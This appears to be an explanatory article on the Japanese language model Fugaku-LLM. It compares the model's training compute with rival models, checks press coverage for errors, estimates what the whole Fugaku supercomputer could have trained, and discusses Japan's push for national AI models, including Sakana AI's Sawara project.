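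### How much training the competitors had

The models were trained with very different amounts of compute. The table compares several models' training compute with Fugaku-LLM's, again estimated from parameters and tokens. The token counts are from Saito and colleagues, except for Fugaku-LLM's and PLaMo-13B's. The PLaMo-13B count is from LLM-jp.

| Model | How it was trained | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Fugaku-LLM = 1) |
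|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-13B v2.0 | From scratch, Japan | 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.7 |
| Fugaku-LLM | From scratch, Japan | 13 billion | 380 billion | 1 |
| CyberAgentLM2-7B | From scratch, Japan | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.8 |
| PLaMo-13B | From scratch, Japan | 13 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.9 |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2 continued in Japanese | 13 billion | 2.1 trillion | 5.5 |
| Sarashina2-13B | From scratch, Japan | 13 billion | 2.1 trillion | 5.5 |
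| Qwen2-7B | From scratch, China | 7 billion | 7 trillion | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | From scratch, United States | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 24 |

Llama 3 8B is smaller than Fugaku-LLM and cheaper to run, but Meta used about 24 times as much compute to train it. Saito and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of its training text, or 15 billion tokens, was Japanese. Japanese developers could build on it from April 2024, and the Swallow team trained it on about 100 billion more tokens to make Llama 3 Swallow 8B.

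Sarashina2-13B is the fairest comparison for Fugaku-LLM because it is also a Japanese model of the same size, trained from scratch. It was trained with 5.5 times the compute, so Japanese developers working from scratch could use far more compute than was used for Fugaku-LLM.

### Japanese evaluation since 2024

Developers no longer judge Japanese models mainly by the tests of early 2024. In November 2024, LLM-jp's *Announcement of Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard* (2024) introduced a ranking, run with Hugging Face, that automatically tests submitted models. Weights & Biases' *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3* replaced Nejumi Neo and added tests of ethics, toxicity and bias, none of which the partners had reported for Fugaku-LLM. *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4* followed because the best models were scoring too close to full marks on the existing tests. It also covers the ability to develop applications.

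In August 2025, the Swallow Project replaced most of its tests with harder ones, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Models now have to reason through these problems without seeing worked examples first. The project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2* still includes Japanese MT-Bench, in its own column, separate from the average of the Japanese tasks.

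## How commentators and researchers received the model

Commentators judged Fugaku-LLM on its usefulness, its engineering and its contribution to Japan's independence in AI. In May 2024 the English-language technology press paid more attention to the last two, and mostly repeated what the partners had announced about the model's quality.

### The first articles

The Next Platform, The Decoder and Tom's Hardware covered the release without reporting any test of the model. Shilov still wrote in Tom's Hardware that it "boasts superior proficiency in Japanese" because its training data was mostly Japanese. The only evidence was the partners' own scores, which can't show what caused the proficiency. Saito and colleagues' later comparison doesn't support his explanation either, since the Japanese models trained from scratch did worse than the adapted foreign ones, though they were also smaller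 on average.

The Decoder reported the claim to first place and the humanities score of 9.18 but left out the average of 5.5. Its readers could easily have thought the model ranked first with a 9.18.

Two of the articles also got the sizes of other models wrong. Shilov compared Fugaku-LLM with "GPT-4's 175 billion" parameters, but that is the size of GPT-3. The Next Platform gave Google's two Gemini Nano models, which are small enough to run on phones, 1.8 and 3.25 trillion parameters instead of 1.8 and 3.25 billion. By those figures, Fugaku-LLM would be more than a hundred times smaller than either Nano model, when it is at least four times larger.

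The Next Platform's most useful coverage was of the engineering. It presented the project as an example for organizations that want to train their own model, and as a sign of how mature the open-source tools had become. It also expected most organizations to retrain existing models, because very few have the machines to train one from scratch.

### What the whole of Fugaku could have trained

The Next Platform fairly called Fugaku-LLM's 380 billion training tokens "a pretty small scale" compared with the trillions used for some English models. But its plan to use the whole of Fugaku to train a model with 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens would take about 11.5 times as long as the original run.

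To find what the whole machine, with 11.5 times as many nodes, could do in the original time, suppose the team multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by the same factor k. Compute then rises by k², so

k² = 11.5, and k ≈ 3.4

This gives a model with about 44 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. The team could also put all the extra compute into more text or into a larger model.

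| Plan for all 158,976 nodes | Parameters | Tokens | Time (original run = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Platform's suggestion | 150 billion | 4.37 trillion | 11.5 |
| Larger model and more text | 44 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1 |
| Same model size, more text | 13 billion | 4.37 trillion | 1 |
| Larger model, same text | 150 billion | 380 billion | 1 |

The third plan would have suited the partners best, since they wanted a model that ordinary computers could run. But all these times assume perfect scaling. In practice, nodes lose more time to communication as their number grows. Every other user of Fugaku would also have had to stop work for at least two weeks.

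The Next Platform added the condition that someone would have to find 4.37 trillion tokens. If 60% of them were Japanese, as in Fugaku-LLM's training data, that would mean finding 2.6 trillion Japanese tokens, compared with the 228 billion the team used.

The training run left 91.3% of Fugaku unused. Even with perfect scaling, the whole machine would have delivered less than half the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 8B in the same time. Matching that model's compute would have taken all of Fugaku more than a month.

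### Signs of use

The Next Platform reported that SambaNova, an American maker of AI hardware, immediately added Fugaku-LLM to Samba-1, the collection of models it offers with its systems. It described the company as "quick to seize any opportunity". Adding a free model to a catalogue takes little effort and doesn't show whether any customer chose it. The third-party GGUF conversion is slightly better evidence of interest, because someone took the trouble to make it.

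Fugaku-LLM drew little activity on Hugging Face. By 25 November 2024, 116 users had liked the base model, and the Fugaku-LLM account had 44 followers. The model's discussion page had no threads. On 18 December, the page where Tokyo Tech and its partners publish the base model listed 67 downloads for the previous month. One Space, a small web application hosted on the site, used the model. Hugging Face judged the activity too low to offer the model through its own hosted service.

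These download figures cover only the base model. Most people who wanted to talk to Fugaku-LLM would have taken the instruction-tuned model or the GGUF version, which Hugging Face counts separately. People could also use the model through Fujitsu's Research Portal without downloading it. The requirement to give contact details may have put some people off. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one person can download a model repeatedly and a company can serve thousands of customers from a single download.

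The figures also date from more than six months after the release, so they don't cover the first weeks, when interest was probably highest. They suggest that by the end of 2024 few developers were building on the base model, which is what a base model is for. By then, developers could choose newer and stronger ones.

Researchers also used the base model, as a data point in the comparisons by Saito and colleagues and the Swallow Project.

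### The argument for a national model

The Decoder linked the release to a wider effort by the Japanese government and companies such as NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank, which were investing hundreds of millions of dollars in language models, partly to depend less on American technology companies. It doubted that the investment would achieve this, because OpenAI had just released a version of GPT-4 optimized for Japanese, and projects with the Japanese government were already using it. The objection is serious because a domestic model makes a country more independent only if people use it, and the government itself was also working with OpenAI.

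Shilov gave more practical motives, namely the shortage of GPUs and Fujitsu's plans for Monaka, a 150-core data-centre processor. Fujitsu could sell more processors if language models ran well on CPUs.

Other countries have made similar arguments for models of their own. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), which surveys more than 18 regions of the world to advise Ukraine, lists autonomy, data protection and national security among the benefits of a national model. It also names Japan as a country where research institutes, universities and companies develop models together, as they did with Fugaku-LLM.

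But many of these benefits don't require training from scratch. Two medical examples in their survey show why. A Swedish hospital group tests GPT-SW3, a model that Swedish developers trained from scratch, on tasks such as summarizing patient records, and one of its senior physicians values having complete control over the model. In Kenya, the organization Jacaranda Health uses UlizaLlama to draft health advice for expectant mothers, which human reviewers check. UlizaLlama derives from Meta's Llama, yet those who deploy it also keep full control of their users' data. Confidentiality depends on where the model runs, and any open-weight model can run on a hospital's own computers. (Fugaku-LLM's licence would forbid the Kenyan use, so a domestic model can even be the less available one.)

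Security of supply is a better argument for a national model. David Ha, chief executive of the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, told a news conference in May 2025 that AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries" as American foreign policy turned inward. Japan should therefore have its own know-how, particularly for defence and cybersecurity, according to The Japan Times (2025).

This threat is greatest for cloud services, which a foreign company can switch off. The company can't switch off a model whose parameters are already stored on a Japanese computer, but it can stop publishing new versions, and an old model soon falls behind. A single domestic model like Fugaku-LLM goes out of date just as fast, so a country's long-term protection comes from having people who can train the next one.

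Judged this way, Fugaku-LLM looks better than its scores suggest, because its official purpose was to develop a training method. It is hard to tell how much of that skill carries over to other projects. The work on dividing a model among thousands of processors should be useful elsewhere, but the optimisation for the A64FX processor is useful mainly on Fugaku and perhaps on Fujitsu's later chips. CyberAgent's larger model of July 2024 isn't evidence either way, since the company had trained models from scratch before joining the project.

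### Sakana AI's change of course

Sakana AI started out on the other side of this debate. Ha and two co-founders set it up in 2023 and chose not to spend its money on training large models. Ha told AFP that a new company that tried had a low chance of success, "especially in Japan", where the resources to run power-hungry data centres are scarce (The Standard, *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech*). When it announced its $200 million Series B, Sakana AI still described training another large model from scratch as "reinventing the wheel" and preferred to combine models that others had made. It also questioned whether ever-larger models were the right route to sovereign AI for "a nation with limited resources", according to eWeek's *Sakana AI Becomes Japan's Most Valuable Unicorn*.

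Sakana followed this approach with its Japanese model Namazu, taking an open-weight model and training it further for Japanese language, culture and business. In *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, 王 (2026) identified the underlying model as Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and argued that Namazu was still some distance from a truly domestic model. This was awkward for Sakana, because Japan plans to select domestic models for its Self-Defense Forces and the company's model is a candidate. In *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*, Faisal (2026) instead named Meta and DeepSeek as the sources. DeepSeek is also Chinese, so the objection largely stands either way.

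On 26 October 2026 the company announced that it would train its own series from scratch after all, under the provisional name Sawara. It planned to start pre-training the small version in December and release its parameters in spring 2027, with a larger version to follow (Sakana AI, 2026). Takuya Akiba, the company's chief scientist, said Sawara would not derive from any other model, so the company would have full control of it. Ha described pre-training as one of three pillars of Japan's AI sovereignty, along with adapting models to Japanese values and combining them with the best foreign ones.

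Cost was one reason for the change. Akiba said that data, training recipes and software had become easier to get. According to 杨's *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (2026), Ha told CNBC that foundation models lose value faster than almost any asset in history, but that training one from scratch was becoming feasible. Yet if models lose value that quickly, Sakana will have to keep paying for new ones.

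Faisal relays further reasons that Ha gave TechCrunch. Ha said open-weight models tend to be biased towards their creators and may refuse to answer questions about Japanese politics. Ha added that government agencies often want to inspect the training data, customize the model and run it on their own premises. Ha also said Japan will want its own systems for national defence, though it will keep using American ones.

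Sakana's own products weaken some of these reasons. The company says it reduced geopolitical bias in Namazu through further training. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) introduced a 30-billion-parameter model, made by continual pre-training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and small enough for customers to run themselves. The model beat an Nvidia model four times its size on average over 25 tests. It drew on research that the Japanese state had supported, so public money was also going into adapting existing models.

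Training data is harder to inspect when a model is adapted from an existing one, because the original developer would have to open its data too. Fugaku-LLM has an advantage here, because CyberAgent could show its secret corpus to a government inspector without publishing it.

In November 2026 Sakana also tested twelve foreign models on JFinBench, a set of 321 questions from that year's Japanese accounting, tax and finance exams. Without tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 93.6. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4, and Kimi K2.6 scored 59.1. Most models' errors came mainly from gaps in knowledge of Japanese rules and institutions, and few came from calculation.

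Both sides can cite these results. The models that scored best on knowledge of Japan are closed, so Japanese developers can't download and adapt them, and the ones they can adapt have gaps that Japanese training text might fill. But American companies evidently covered Japanese tax law in training their models without building a national model. Larger open-weight models also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.82, which makes it less likely that a 13-billion-parameter model could fill the gaps. Web access and a computer terminal raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's score to 92.9, so looking up facts compensates for much of the missing knowledge. The test included no Japanese model trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much such training would add.

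Sawara would not make Japan independent in every respect. Akiba said developers compete for GPUs as well as research talent, and Japan gets its leading GPUs from American companies. Fugaku-LLM, released in 2024, went further towards hardware independence because its makers trained it on Fujitsu's processors. Ha acknowledged to TechCrunch that a domestic model alone won't end Japan's reliance on foreign AI.
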